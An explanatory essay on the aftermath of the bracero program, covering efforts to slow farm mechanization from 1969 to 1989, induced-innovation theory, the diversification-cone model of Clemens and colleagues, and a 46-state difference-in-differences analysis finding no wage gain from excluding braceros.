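In 1969, Burton Cargill and George Rossmiller of Michigan State University published a three-volume study of harvest machinery for the US Department of Labor. They expected most of the machines then in development to succeed, and farms to need no seasonal workers within a decade. They urged the government to train farm workers for other jobs, as the economist Philip Martin recalls in a 2024 report for the Center for Immigration Studies.

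The advocates who had fought to end the bracero program had to decide how to respond to the machines. Between 1969 and 1989, a union asked California to tax the machines, another group sued the university that had helped invent them, and a secretary of agriculture said he would stop funding them. These efforts are the closest farm precedent for slowing a labor-saving technology directly.

### What the harvester was worth

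Schmitz and Seckler compared the tomato harvester's benefit to society with the public and private money spent developing it. They estimated a gross social return of around 1,000 percent, or about ten dollars for every dollar spent, before counting the wages that displaced pickers lost. The return was still highly favorable after allowing for full repayment of those wages.

By Runsten and LeVeen's figures, growers saved $5.41 to $7.47 a ton by harvesting the 1970 crop by machine instead of by hand, or $18 million to $25 million in total. Harvest work had fallen by 224,000 worker-weeks since 1964. Union pickers of table grapes won $1.75 an hour in 1966, according to Martin's Center for Immigration Studies report, which comes to $70 for a 40-hour week. If each lost week was worth that much, the lost pay was about $16 million a year, even if no displaced picker found other work. Repaying all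 of it would have taken most of the saving, but not all.

Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The harvester passed that test, but nobody compensated the losers. Schmitz and Seckler called for policies that would share the gains and losses of new technology more evenly.

It is harder to say who should have received such a payment. Most of the pickers in 1964 had been braceros, whom Congress had already shut out. The machine mainly deprived domestic pickers of the chance to take over those jobs.

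### The union's proposals

In February 1978, leaders of the United Farm Workers, the main union of California's field hands, told the University of California's governing board that they did not oppose mechanization, according to the union's account in *The Farm Workers' Next Battle*, published in The Nation. They argued that inventing the machines was half of the university's job, and that the other half was helping the workers who lost their jobs. James Kendrick, the university's vice president for agriculture, replied that the university did not "compensate losers among conflicting societal interests".

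The union first tried to limit machines through its contracts, but this failed because a grower who agreed to limits had to compete with growers who had not. It then turned to the legislature, where Assemblyman Art Torres introduced two bills in the spring of 1977. The first would have required a study of the social effects before the state spent public money on mechanization research. The second would have taxed those who profited directly from the machines to support displaced workers, roughly the payment that Schmitz and Seckler had found affordable. A committee defeated both. A union spokesman also asked the state Assembly for a moratorium on research that displaced workers, according to Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* (1978).

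The union predicted that machines would eliminate more than 120,000 jobs harvesting thirteen crops. Its best evidence was the electronic tomato sorter, which cut the crew on each harvester from 15–20 workers to 2–6. The Assembly's research office projected that sorters would displace at least 7,500 people in 1977.

The union also disputed the university's claim that mechanization kept food cheap. It pointed out that the price of canned tomatoes had risen 111 percent since 1964, while food prices overall had risen 90 percent. But that comparison does not show what a can would have cost if people had still picked the crop by hand. By 1970 growers were again selling tomatoes at the 1964 price, and the few canneries that bought them may have kept part of the saving.

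The Farm Labor Organizing Committee, which represented migrant tomato pickers in Ohio, took a similar position. It welcomed machines as long as employers or the government retrained displaced workers and supported their families until they found other jobs. Vandermeer (1981), a University of Michigan biologist and active supporter of the committee, reports this in *Agricultural Research and Social Conflict*.

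Vandermeer also argued that researchers could have invented different things. When he asked tomato pickers how to improve their work, they suggested ways to avoid stooping, a better container for the fruit and an end to pesticide spraying. Researchers rarely worked on such problems, he thought, because companies steered research with fairly small grants. Bishopric Products, which made storage tanks for breweries, gave Purdue University $83,910 for research on storing tomato concentrate in bulk. Vandermeer estimated that the public had spent more than twice as much as private companies on tomato mechanization research at three Midwestern universities, though his totals depend on a guess that each researcher spent a tenth of their time on this work.

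### The lawsuit against the University of California

In 1979, farm workers and the California Agrarian Action Project, a Davis group that helped small farmers, sued the University of California. They claimed that the university's work on labor-saving machines favored large farms and deprived farm workers of jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*. They also claimed that some members of the university's governing board had interests in companies that profited from the research, and that using public money to help private producers was an illegal gift.

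The plaintiffs' main example was the tomato harvester, which they said had put 18,000 farm workers out of work and 3,500 growers out of business. The union estimated that 32,000 jobs had been lost, but it counted from the 1964 workforce, so its figure included jobs that braceros had already lost when they were excluded.

The plaintiffs dropped some of their claims and judges dismissed others, leaving one under the Hatch Act of 1887, which gives states federal money for agricultural research. In 1987, Judge Raymond Marsh of Alameda County ruled that the act required the university to give "primary consideration" to small family farmers. He also said that Congress had meant the research to help consumers and maintain employment. He gave the university 90 days to plan how to revise its $116-million-a-year research program and told it to be ready to report to the court annually for five years.

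Even this victory offered farm workers little. The ruling put small farmers first. It required the university to set up a review process but did not block the development of any machine. University lawyers said the order would interfere with academic freedom.

The Court of Appeals of California reversed the judgment in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* on 25 May 1989. The judges noted that the phrase "small family farmer" appears neither in the Hatch Act nor in its legislative history. They reasoned that where a law does not address a question, a court should accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administers it, and the Department of Agriculture had approved the university's procedures. Congress had also passed a separate law to support research for small farms, which suggested that it had not meant to narrow the Hatch Act. The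 judges added that courts were "not the forum to debate national farm policy".

The appeal therefore did not settle whether the research had harmed anyone. The trial court had never found that Hatch Act money paid for research that injured farmers or workers. That money was also a small part of the research station's budget. The Court of Appeals put all federal funding at 3 percent of the total, although the Los Angeles Times reported that it helped pay for 528 of the university's 1,327 farm research projects.

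### Bergland's refusal to fund labor-saving research

Bob Bergland, President Jimmy Carter's secretary of agriculture, took up the same cause in Washington. In 1979 he refused to put federal money into "any project that reduces the need for farm labor", according to three agricultural engineers, Yoav Sarig, James Thompson and Galen Brown. The engineers wanted the government to resume the funding, and the Center for Immigration Studies published their paper two decades after Bergland's refusal.

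Vandermeer gives a longer statement from a February 1980 magazine article, in which Bergland said he could not justify federal money for machines that might raise efficiency but also damage the soil, pollute the environment, "displace willing workers" and reduce competition. This version is less sweeping because it objects to a combination of harms, not to every machine that saves labor.

The department's own report on the structure of farming, *A Time to Choose* (1981), came out as Bergland was leaving office and was milder still. It did not propose a ban, but suggested that the past emphasis on labor-saving technology "may be less appropriate" because other resources, such as energy, were becoming scarcer and more expensive relative to labor. It also described federal support for research at state universities as almost totally undirected, so a secretary of agriculture had little control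 over what those universities did with it.

The federal government also paid for little of the university's mechanization research. By the union's figures, it covered 6.4 percent in 1975–76, while the state's general fund covered 69.5 percent. Bergland's refusal could have affected the department's own laboratories much more. By 2000, according to the engineers' paper, the department had only one harvest mechanization project, and it was poorly funded.

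The engineers blame Bergland for this decline, but he left office in January 1981 and his successors could have restored the money. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported that the executive branch repeatedly tried to cut research on crop handling and marketing because it thought private companies could pay for it. So even officials who never worried about farm workers' jobs had a reason to spend less on farm technology.

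### The return of Mexican workers

During the same years, growers regained the Mexican labor they had lost when the bracero program ended. Few of these workers could come legally, because in December 1964 the Labor Department had tightened the rules for the separate visa program that brought in Caribbean workers, just as western growers hoped to use it for Mexicans. The new rules limited most jobs to 120 days and raised the minimum wage for workers on these visas in California from $1.00 to $1.40 an hour. Western growers had all left the program by 1968, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors guest worker visas.

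Many Mexican workers at first waited for the bracero program to come back, then began to cross the border without papers. The Border Patrol made about 35,000 apprehensions of Mexicans in 1964 and nearly 617,000 in 1974. Every annual report of the immigration service from 1965 to 1970 attributed the increase to the end of the bracero program.

These figures can include the same person more than once, because agents could arrest someone several times in a year. They also depend on how hard the Border Patrol was looking, but the increase is far too large for enforcement alone to explain. The end of the bracero program was probably a major cause, though not the only one. Congress also capped permanent immigration from the Western Hemisphere in 1965, and later falls in the value of the peso made American wages more attractive.

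In the early 1980s, unauthorized workers were still less than a quarter of farm workers and worked mainly in a few California crops, according to Martin's Center for Immigration Studies report. Since the mid-1990s they have made up about half of the workers on American crop farms. Growers responded to the larger supply of labor by planting more hand-picked fruits and vegetables.

### Which harvests stayed manual

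In 1978 the union named nine crops that it expected university research to mechanize soon. The two Center for Immigration Studies papers, from 2000 and 2024, show what happened to eight of them:

| Crop | How growers harvested it decades later |
|---|---|
| Wine grapes | Almost entirely by machine |
| Raisin grapes | About a third by machine in California |
| Cherries | By machine for processing; by hand for fresh sweet cherries |
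| Peaches | Mostly by hand |
| Apricots | Mostly by hand |
| Lettuce | By hand |
| Fresh tomatoes | By hand |
| Melons | By hand |

The engineers estimated in 2000 that about 20 vegetable crops and 25 fruit crops still had no practical harvesting machine. People picked 20 to 25 percent of the country's vegetable acreage and 40 to 45 percent of its fruit acreage by hand.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of this the funding dispute caused, and it would be hard to do. Bergland's refusal applied to every crop at once, leaving no unaffected crops for comparison. Unauthorized migration was also rising then. Either change could have reduced growers' interest in machines, and national totals cannot separate their effects.

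The available evidence suggests that the labor supply and the crops mattered more than the funding dispute. The slowdown in mechanization seems to have started before the dispute. The Center for Immigration Studies paper calls 1960 to 1975 a period of massive mechanization, but the average labor needed to harvest an acre of fruit, nuts or vegetables had fallen only 20 percent by 1976. Growers had also kept their lettuce crews even though a test harvester already existed. According to the paper, growers generally use hand labor as long as they can find workers at a reasonable cost, and the supply of workers remained good from 1980 to 1995.

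They consider bruising the most important obstacle. A machine that shakes a tree bruises the fruit, which a cannery might accept but a supermarket will not. It also cannot easily tell a ripe apple from an unripe one. European researchers, whom Bergland's policy did not affect, had done most of the work on fruit-picking robots by 2000. Their robots still cost more than conventional harvesting and missed 20 to 30 percent of the crop.

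The loss of public money may still have delayed some machines. The tomato harvester had taken about twelve years to develop, longer than most growers could have paid for on their own. A research project that ended in 1980 might have produced a machine in the 1990s if it had continued. But manufacturers and growers kept developing harvesters for hot peppers, fresh sweet corn and snap beans, and in 1995 Florida's citrus growers began paying for their own program when they ran short of pickers.

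### What happened to farm workers' pay

Farm workers' average hourly earnings remained about half those of other workers until the 2008–09 recession. Martin attributes this to the continued supply of unauthorized workers. Congressional testimony had put farm wages at 36 percent of industrial wages in 1959, so farm workers may have gained some ground after the bracero program ended. But the two figures use different comparison groups, so they can't be used to measure any gain.

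By 2019, farm earnings had risen to almost 60 percent of nonfarm earnings. Unauthorized migration from Mexico had slowed, states had raised their minimum wages, and shoppers were buying more fresh produce. The federal government was also funding farm mechanization again, and between 2008 and 2018 USDA agencies spent $287.7 million on 213 projects to automate or mechanize work on fruits, vegetables and similar crops.

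Farm workers' relative pay rose while the government funded labor-saving research and stayed low during the decades when it funded little. Scarce labor probably caused both the higher pay and the funding, and most of the new machines were not yet in the fields at the time. The comparison therefore cannot show that research funding is harmless to workers, but it gives no sign that withholding the funding raised their pay.

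## Why scarcer workers need not earn more: the economic theory

Critics of the bracero program expected fewer workers to mean higher pay. They would have been right if nothing else on the farm had changed. With the same field and equipment but fewer pickers, a grower gets more from each remaining picker. Economists call the extra output from one more hour of work labor's marginal product. Employers competing for workers bid the wage up to roughly the value of that output, so when workers leave and marginal product rises, pay rises too.

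But growers who lost the braceros changed their farms. Since the 1930s, economists have worked out that such changes reduce how much workers' pay rises when they are scarcer, and under some conditions eliminate the rise.

### Inventions that save what has become expensive

The British economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of labor and capital is "itself a spur to invention", and that the new inventions use less of whichever has become more expensive. He called these inventions "induced", and used "autonomous" for inventions that come from scientific progress regardless of prices.

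Hicks thought that induced inventions would not usually cancel out workers' gains. In his view, the effect depends on whether the new machine would have been profitable at the old wages. If not, employers adopt it only because labor has become expensive, and it slows the rise in pay without reversing it. If it would have been profitable, it can leave workers worse off than before the shortage. Hicks considered such inventions uncommon and thought they mattered most in industries that had kept old methods for a long time.

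California's canning tomatoes may have been one of those industries. By 1970 the harvester was saving growers more than $5 a ton, but it is unclear whether it would have saved them money at 1963 wages. Few growers bought one then, but cheap labor was only one reason, along with small farms and reluctant canneries.

*Induced Innovation and Agricultural Development* (Hayami and Ruttan, 1971) summarizes W. E. G. Salter's objection to Hicks's theory. Salter argued that a competitive firm already pays each input what it adds to output, so a dollar saved on land is as good as a dollar saved on labor, and the firm has no particular reason to look for labor savings. The economist Syed Ahmad replied in 1966 that firms choose among several possible inventions that would cost about the same to develop, and that prices determine which is best. Suppose a company can develop either a harvester that saves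 six hours of picking per acre or a seed that saves $15 of land and fertilizer per acre. At $2 an hour, the harvester saves only $12 per acre, so the company develops the seed. At $3 an hour, the harvester saves $18, so the company develops the harvester.

Hayami and Ruttan (1970), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change in Agricultural Development*, applied the idea to whole countries by comparing the United States and Japan between 1880 and 1960. American farmers had plenty of land and few workers, and their new technology was mainly mechanical. Japanese farmers had little land, and their new technology was mainly biological and chemical. Hicks would have expected this pattern, though two countries are a small sample and they differed in many other ways.

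Public laboratories do not sell machines, so their reason for responding to wages is less obvious. Hayami and Ruttan suggest that farmers press them to respond. Scientists may care mostly about recognition from their peers, but they earn it by solving problems that farmers consider urgent. The tomato harvester developed in much this way, since growers paid for serious work on it only once they feared losing the braceros. Hayami and Ruttan do not claim that all farm technology is induced, since general scientific progress also makes some inventions cheaper.

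### When scarcity speeds technology up and when it slows it down

Many economic models of long-run growth imply the opposite of Hicks's idea, because a new tool is less profitable to develop when fewer workers can use it. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) showed that scarce labor encourages technology that lowers labor's marginal product and discourages technology that raises it.

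San gives a farm example of each. A tomato harvester lets a grower bring in the same crop with fewer people. A grower who owns one gains less from hiring another picker, so growers have more reason to buy one when pickers are scarce. A new fertilizer instead raises the yield from the same land and labor. Each worker then produces more, and a grower who is short of workers gains less from buying it.

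The condition has a simple mathematical form. Write output as G(L, θ), where L is the amount of labor and θ is the level of technology, and let C(θ) be the cost of developing that technology. A developer keeps improving the technology until one more step would add no more to output than it costs. When L falls, the direction in which that stopping point moves depends on the sign of one quantity:

∂²G/∂L∂θ

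This quantity is the effect of better technology on the marginal product of labor. It is also the effect of an extra worker on the value of better technology, because the order of the two derivatives does not matter. When workers are scarce, developers improve the technology more if the quantity is negative, as for the harvester, and less if it is positive, as for the fertilizer.

Whether a technology raises or lowers workers' marginal product depends on the whole production process, not only on the tool. If a field holds only so much fruit and nothing else can replace a picker, a grower whose pickers get a device that doubles their speed needs fewer of them. Acemoglu shows that a technology that makes workers more productive can lower their marginal product when labor and capital are hard to substitute for each other. Machines that take over tasks from people usually lower marginal product.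 Acemoglu leaves open which kind of technology is more common in practice and expects the answer to vary by period and industry.

In both cases, wages rise less than scarcity alone would have raised them, because developers respond to scarce labor with either more of the technology that lowers labor's marginal product or less of the technology that raises it.

One of Acemoglu's numerical examples makes it possible to calculate how much. Technology there shifts tasks from workers to capital, the amount of land and capital is fixed at 1, and the formulas work out as follows:

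technology: θ = 1 − L^(1/3)

wage: w = (1 − θ) × L^(−2/3)

With a workforce of 1/64, the technology θ is 3/4 and the wage is 4. If the workforce falls by roughly half, to 1/125, θ rises to 4/5 and the wage rises to 5, a gain of 25 percent. Had θ stayed at 3/4, the wage would have risen to 6.25, a gain of 56 percent.

Acemoglu also shows that technology's response to scarcer labor can be strong enough to lower pay. With slightly different exponents, the wage becomes L^(1/3), where L is the number of workers, so halving the workforce would reduce the wage by about a fifth. This can happen because the companies that develop technology are not the ones that hire the workers, and neither takes full account of the other's choices.

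Scarcity does not necessarily make an economy more productive, even where it speeds up mechanization. In a fully competitive market, firms have already chosen the methods that earn the most with the workers available, so a small push toward another method adds nothing. Scarcity can raise productivity only if something was holding technology back, such as a developer that charges more for a machine than it costs to make, or know-how that spreads to firms that did not pay for it. Technology may have been held back in tomato growing, since the canneries had given the harvester little support.

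### Three predictions for farm wages

Clemens and colleagues turned these ideas into a model of farming in which the wage can stay exactly the same after a third of the workers leave. Each place in the model grows one crop and sells it at a world price that its harvest is too small to affect. The amount of land is fixed, and growers can rent as much equipment as they want at the going rate. They can harvest by hand or, in some crops, by machine, which takes less labor per acre. Growers compete for workers, and no grower is large enough to set the wage.

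In the hand method, labor (L) and land (T) combine into a bundle (X), which combines with capital (K) to produce the crop (Y):

X = [a × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × T^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y = [K^((μ−1)/μ) + X^((μ−1)/μ)]^(μ/(μ−1))

The number a measures how heavily the method relies on labor. The machine method has the same form, with a smaller number in place of a. The Greek letter σ measures how easily growers can substitute between labor and land, and μ measures how easily they can substitute between the bundle and capital. If σ is 1.6, a 10 percent rise in the wage relative to the cost of land leads growers to use about 16 percent less labor per acre.

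What happens to pay when the braceros leave depends on what growers can change. Clemens and colleagues measure the effect with a wage semielasticity, which is the proportional change in the wage per unit of the workforce excluded. If growers can change nothing, it is approximately:

s_K × [s_L/(s_L + s_T)]/μ + [s_T/(s_L + s_T)]/σ

Here s_K, s_L and s_T are the shares of the crop's value that go to capital, labor and land, with materials such as seed counted as part of land. Clemens and colleagues set these at 0.54, 0.39 and 0.07, and set both μ and σ at 1.6:

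0.54 × (0.39/0.46)/1.6 + (0.07/0.46)/1.6 = 0.286 + 0.095 = 0.381

They round this to 0.4. In a state where braceros were 30 percent of seasonal workers, excluding them would raise wages by 0.4 × 0.30, or about 12 percent.

Most of that gain, 0.286, comes from fewer workers sharing the same equipment, and it disappears if growers rent less equipment as their crews shrink. The remaining 0.095 comes from having more land per worker and would raise wages by about 3 percent. If growers can also switch between harvest methods, this part disappears too, so the semielasticity is zero and wages do not rise.

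The 12 and 3 percent are rough. The formula applies to small changes and somewhat understates the effect of losing 30 percent of the workforce. The value of 1.6 for σ comes from a study of postwar American agriculture that did not separate land from capital, so it mostly reflects how easily capital replaces labor. Clemens and colleagues acknowledge that land may be a much poorer substitute for labor. If σ were 0.5, wages would rise about 9 percent instead of 3 once capital adjusted. But the prediction of no gain does not depend on these values, as long as growers use both methods before and after the workers leave.

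### An invented example with 160 acres

The third prediction is the surprising one, and it is easiest to see with numbers. The following ones are invented. A valley has 160 acres of a crop. Harvesting an acre by hand takes 10 hours of labor and brings in $100 after all costs except wages. Harvesting it by machine takes 4 hours and brings in $82, because the machine costs money and wastes some fruit. At a wage of w dollars an hour, a farmer earns the same either way when:

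100 − 10w = 82 − 4w

The solution is $3 an hour, which leaves the farmer $70 an acre with either method. Suppose that domestic workers and braceros together supply 1,000 hours of labor, and that excluding the braceros cuts this to 700:

| | 1,000 hours | 700 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Acres harvested by hand | 60 | 10 |
| Acres harvested by machine | 100 | 150 |
| Hourly wage | $3 | $3 |
| Total wages | $3,000 | $2,100 |
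| Farmers' income after wages | $11,200 | $11,200 |

Competition keeps the wage at $3. If it rose above that, every farmer would want to use a machine. They would need only 640 of the 700 hours available, so the wage would fall. If the wage dropped below $3, every farmer would want to harvest by hand, which would take 1,600 hours, and they would bid the wage back up. The domestic workers still earn $2,100 for their 700 hours. The valley's income falls by $900, which is what the braceros used to earn.

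The range in which this works is called the diversification cone. In the example, it runs from 4 hours of labor per acre, where machines harvest everything, to 10, where farmers harvest everything by hand. Within that range, losing workers changes how many acres farmers harvest by each method but not what an hour of work is worth.

A cone exists only if each method is better at some level of labor per acre. If the machine brought in $100 an acre, nobody would harvest by hand at any wage. Clemens and colleagues argue that old and new methods often overlap, noting that American farmers used horses alongside tractors for half a century. The methods also overlapped in California's canning tomatoes, though only narrowly, since few growers were using harvesters by 1964.

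### Where the wage starts to rise

If the valley has fewer than 640 hours of labor, the farmers can't harvest all the land even by machine. They can no longer save labor by switching methods, so they compete for workers and the wage rises. It rises abruptly in the example because each method takes a fixed number of hours per acre. In the model of Clemens and colleagues, farmers can also use a little less labor with the same method, so the wage rises gradually.

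The wage can rise only until farmers would do better to take land out of the crop. Clemens and colleagues call this point the shutdown margin and measure it in labor per acre. With fewer workers than that, farmers take some land out of the crop and the wage stops rising. If an acre in the valley could earn $50 as pasture with no hired labor, a farmer with a machine would pay at most $8 an hour, since $82 minus $50 leaves $32 for four hours of work. If the land had no other use, the farmer could pay up to $20.50.

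Growers can also stop growing a crop that has no harvesting machine. When the braceros leave, the wage for harvesting such a crop rises only until growers start to plant something else. If some land had already been taken out of the crop, the wage was already at that limit and does not change. White asparagus roughly fits the first case. Piece rates rose for two years, and then most California growers gave up the crop, though competition from Taiwan also pushed them out.

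Growers can also switch crops, without adopting a machine or shutting down. If the second method in the valley were instead a different crop that takes 4 hours an acre and brings in $82, the arithmetic would be the same. Clemens and colleagues point out that their model is mathematically equivalent to one in which farmers move to crops that need less labor. In 1963 a congressman warned that farmers would replace lettuce with grain, and that switch is another way the wage could stay flat.

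The model assumes a fixed set of methods, but an invention can add to them. A new harvester can create a cone for a crop that did not have one, as probably happened with pickling cucumbers in Michigan a few years after the braceros left. Pay for harvesting such a crop could rise at first and then fall part of the way back when the machine arrives.

The prediction for jobs follows from the prediction for pay. In an earlier version of their study, Clemens and colleagues assumed that domestic workers decide whether to do farm work based on the wage. If the wage does not rise, no more of them enter farm work to replace the braceros. If it does rise, some enter, which makes the raise smaller. Clemens and colleagues cite studies suggesting that few people move into farm work when it pays more, so this effect is probably modest.

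### How well the assumptions fit

The model is most doubtful in the short run. It assumes that growers can switch methods freely, but tomato growers needed new seed, a machine and a cannery that would accept the fruit, and machines took two seasons to reach most of the crop. Wages could therefore rise for a season or two even if the long-run effect were zero, and pay for tomato harvest workers did jump in 1965.

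The assumption of a world price also fits tomatoes poorly. California grew more than half of the country's canning tomatoes, and the price growers received jumped when the state's crop shrank in 1965. A higher price makes the fruit that machines waste more valuable, so it raises the wage at which the two methods are equally profitable. In the valley, if the difference in earnings per acre grew from $18 to $24, that wage would rise from $3 to $4.

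Clemens and colleagues also start by treating braceros and domestic workers as interchangeable. An earlier version of their paper relaxes this assumption by splitting farm jobs into skilled and unskilled ones. If braceros did mostly unskilled work that made skilled workers more productive, excluding braceros could reduce the average pay of the domestic workers who remained. A foreman with no crew, for example, is worth less to a grower. If this was common, even a forecast of flat wages might be too optimistic.

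The model has the most trouble explaining land values. Farmers in the valley earn $11,200 with or without the braceros. In general, if the crop price, equipment cost and wage don't change, the model leaves the same amount for the land. Yet San found that farmland lost value in the counties that had relied most on foreign labor, and growers fought to keep the program. One possible explanation is that pay rose in some of the exposed crops without raising the state average much. Another is that braceros were worth more to growers than domestic workers at the same hourly wage, because growers could count on having them at harvest.

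## Measuring the effect on farm wages and jobs, 1966–2018

Wage records can show whether farm pay rose after the braceros left. But for fifty years, almost nobody who evaluated the policy compared states that had lost many braceros with states that had lost few or none.

### Early verdicts

Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, had spent years campaigning to end the program. His 1966 report on the first season without it, *Year of Transition*, credited exclusion with creating "tens of thousands of jobs" for American workers. Clemens and colleagues reexamined his evidence. Wirtz cited a rise in domestic seasonal employment in California, Michigan and Texas between 1964 and 1965, and a nationwide rise in farm wages in 1965. He did not check whether employment had also risen in states without braceros. His wage evidence weakens his claim, because wages also rose in places that had never had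 braceros, and exclusion can hardly explain the increase there.

A Senate report made the same mistake that year. It concluded from pay increases in California, Arizona and Texas between 1964 and 1965 that excluding braceros had raised farm wages, although its own figures included similar increases in dozens of states without braceros.

Varden Fuller, who wrote about farm labor, came closer to a real test in 1967 by comparing California with the rest of the country. He noted with surprise that in 1965 and 1966 the state's farm wages had risen "at virtually the same rate as in the nation at large". People had believed that the departure of the braceros pushed up wages in California and that the higher wages drew in domestic workers. Fuller's comparison covered only one state over two years, which is not much evidence. Economists at the Department of Agriculture also doubted the official account,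 reporting in 1967 that neither growers nor the state employment service had managed to recruit a workforce to take over the braceros' jobs.

In 1974, Donald Wise simulated how wages in two California crops would have changed if growers had lost their braceros while the program was still running. He calculated the new wages from assumptions about how strongly growers and workers respond to pay. He did not measure what happened to wages after growers actually lost their braceros, so the simulation could not show whether those assumptions were right.

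In a 1980 study, Lamar Jones and Randolph Rice followed farm wages and employment in four states from 1954 to 1977 and detected no effect from the end of the bracero program. They had no figures for the number of braceros in each state, so they could not tell which of the four had lost the most workers. They also had no comparison group of states with few or no braceros. If ending the program had raised pay by 5 percent while a national trend lowered it by 5 percent, their method would have shown no change.

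Larry Morgan and Bruce Gardner reached the opposite conclusion in 1982. They studied seven states that had relied heavily on braceros, using data from 1953 to 1978, and found that farm wages were lower from 1953 to 1964, while the program ran, than afterward. But farm wages rose greatly nationwide between 1953 and 1978, and their regressions did not control for this.

Suppose a state never had any braceros and its farm wage rose by 2 cents an hour every year, from 80 cents in 1953 to $1.30 in 1978. The wage would average 91 cents through 1964 and $1.17 afterward. Morgan and Gardner's method would still attribute the 26-cent difference to the bracero program.

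Later writers nonetheless treated the question as settled. In 1998 Philip Martin wrote, without giving a source, that excluding braceros had raised farm wages by 30 to 50 percent. Both Democrats and Republicans said at a 2004 congressional hearing that the program had reduced American workers' pay and employment. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, agreed in a 2006 review. It relied on Wise's simulation and Morgan and Gardner's regressions, and left out Jones and Rice, who had found no effect.

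### Rebuilding the record

Comparing states required knowing how many braceros worked in each. Clemens and colleagues gathered the figures from archives around Washington and from the presidential libraries in Abilene, Kansas, and Independence, Missouri. The numbers for 1943–1947 and 1954–1973 were spread over six government publications in four archives. For 1948–1953, they found figures for only 15 states.

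The figures came from a monthly survey by the Labor Department's state employment offices, which covered areas with more than 500 migrant or seasonal farm workers. Between 20,000 and 25,000 farmers typically responded each month. The survey counted workers as seasonal if they were hired for fewer than 150 days in a row, and it separated foreign workers from domestic ones. It classed domestic workers as local (living within commuting distance), intrastate (from elsewhere in the state) or interstate (from another state). The instructions excluded anyone who had entered the country illegally, so the counts do not include unauthorized workers.

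Clemens and colleagues also used two wage series that the Department of Agriculture published from farmers' quarterly reports. The hourly series covers every state from 1948 to 1971. The daily series, for workers who did not get meals from the farmer, runs from 1942 to 1975 but leaves out California, Oregon and Washington in most quarters after 1949. The hourly series is the better test because California had most of the country's braceros by 1962.

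Farmers reported the average rate for hired farm labor in their locality, rather than the wages they paid, on the form. Their answers therefore cover all hired farm workers there, including braceros while they were present. This could distort the results in two ways.

If growers paid braceros less than domestic workers, the average wage would rise when the braceros left, even if nobody got a raise. In a district with seven domestic pickers at $1 an hour and three braceros at 80 cents, the average would rise from 94 cents to $1 after exclusion, an apparent gain of 6 percent. Many observers said that braceros earned less, and none said they earned more, so Clemens and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit on what domestic workers gained.

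The other distortion could hide a gain, because the local average also includes hired hands who did not compete with braceros, such as year-round livestock workers. If pickers' pay rose by 6 percent and half of the area's hired workers were not pickers, the average might rise by only 3 percent. Pay for harvesting tomatoes jumped in 1965, and a statewide average could easily have hidden that increase.

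Farmers may also have reported carelessly or dishonestly. Clemens and colleagues checked the survey's national count of Mexican workers against Mexico's records of departing braceros, and the two agreed well. This check supports the worker counts more than the wages, which have no such outside check. *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, a later comment on the study in Econ Journal Watch, mainly criticizes the quality of the data.

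### Comparing 46 states

Clemens and colleagues measured each state's exposure as the Mexican share of its hired seasonal workers, averaged over the months of 1955. They chose a year near the program's peak, well before the government began restricting it, so that growers' reactions to the restrictions could not affect the measure. New Hampshire and Rhode Island had no figures for 1955, which left 46 of the 48 mainland states.

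To graph the results, they sorted the states into three groups. Six states had an exposure above 20 percent, and braceros made up, on average, about a third of their seasonal workforce in the late 1950s. Another 17 states had an exposure above zero but below 20 percent, and the average bracero share there was only 3 to 4 percent. The other 23 states had no braceros in 1955.

Five of the six high-exposure states are certain: Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas. The text of the September 2017 manuscript lists Arkansas as the sixth, but the note to its wage graph lists Nebraska and puts Arkansas in the low-exposure group. The note is probably more accurate about the graph, since it assigns all 46 states to a group. The discrepancy does not affect the main estimates, because they use each state's exact exposure instead of the groups.

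Those estimates come from a difference-in-differences equation like the one San used for patents, with states in place of crops:

y_st = α_s + β_t + γ × (ℓ_s × A_t) + ε_st

Here y_st is the outcome, such as the wage, in state s at time t, and ℓ_s is the state's exposure. α_s and β_t are state and quarter effects. The quarter effect removes the national rise in wages that misled Morgan and Gardner. A_t is 0 through 1964 and 1 from 1965 on, and ε_st is the variation the equation leaves unexplained.

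The key coefficient is γ, the extra change in the outcome after 1964 per unit of exposure. When the outcome is the logarithm of the wage, γ is the wage semielasticity. In the model, it is 0.4 if growers can change nothing, 0.1 if they can change only their equipment, and zero if they can also change their harvest methods or crops.

The comparison is valid only if wages in exposed and unexposed states would have moved in parallel without exclusion. Nobody can observe that directly, but similar trends before 1965 make it more believable, and the graph provides some evidence on those trends.

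### What happened to wages

The graph plots average inflation-adjusted hourly farm pay in each group from 1948 to 1971. Wages in the high- and low-exposure states followed similar trends before and after the program ended. *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that real wages rose about 14 percent in both groups between 1964 and 1969, and about 21 percent in states that had never had braceros. The American Economic Association's *Protecting American jobs?* (2018) reproduces the published version of the graph and also describes pay in the high-exposure states as rising more slowly, if anything, than in states with no exposure.

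We cannot conclude that exclusion cut farm workers' pay by 7 percent, because the states without braceros included much of the Deep South, where farm wages were low and may have been catching up for other reasons. One may be the federal minimum wage, which first covered farm workers in the late 1960s. It applied to only about a third of them, but it would have raised pay most where pay was lowest.

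Comparing the high- and low-exposure states is more informative. The high-exposure states lost about a third of their seasonal workers, while the low-exposure states lost 3 or 4 percent. With a semielasticity of 0.4, wages would have risen about 12 percentage points more in the high-exposure states. With 0.1, they would have risen about 3 points more. The actual gap was close to zero, which clearly contradicts the 12-point prediction, but a 3-point gap is harder to judge by eye.

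The regressions are more precise. They gave these estimates of the semielasticity:

| Wage series | Years | Semielasticity | Standard error | p-value for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 1948–1971 | −0.083 | 0.065 | 0.008 |
| Daily | 1942–1975 | −0.110 | 0.092 | 0.026 |
| Hourly | 1960–1970 | −0.075 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Daily | 1960–1970 | −0.041 | 0.054 | 0.012 |

All four estimates are slightly negative. The first implies that wages in a state where braceros had been 30 percent of seasonal workers ended up about 2.5 percent lower than if they had followed the trend in unexposed states. In a separate regression using wages in dollars, the difference was about a cent an hour.

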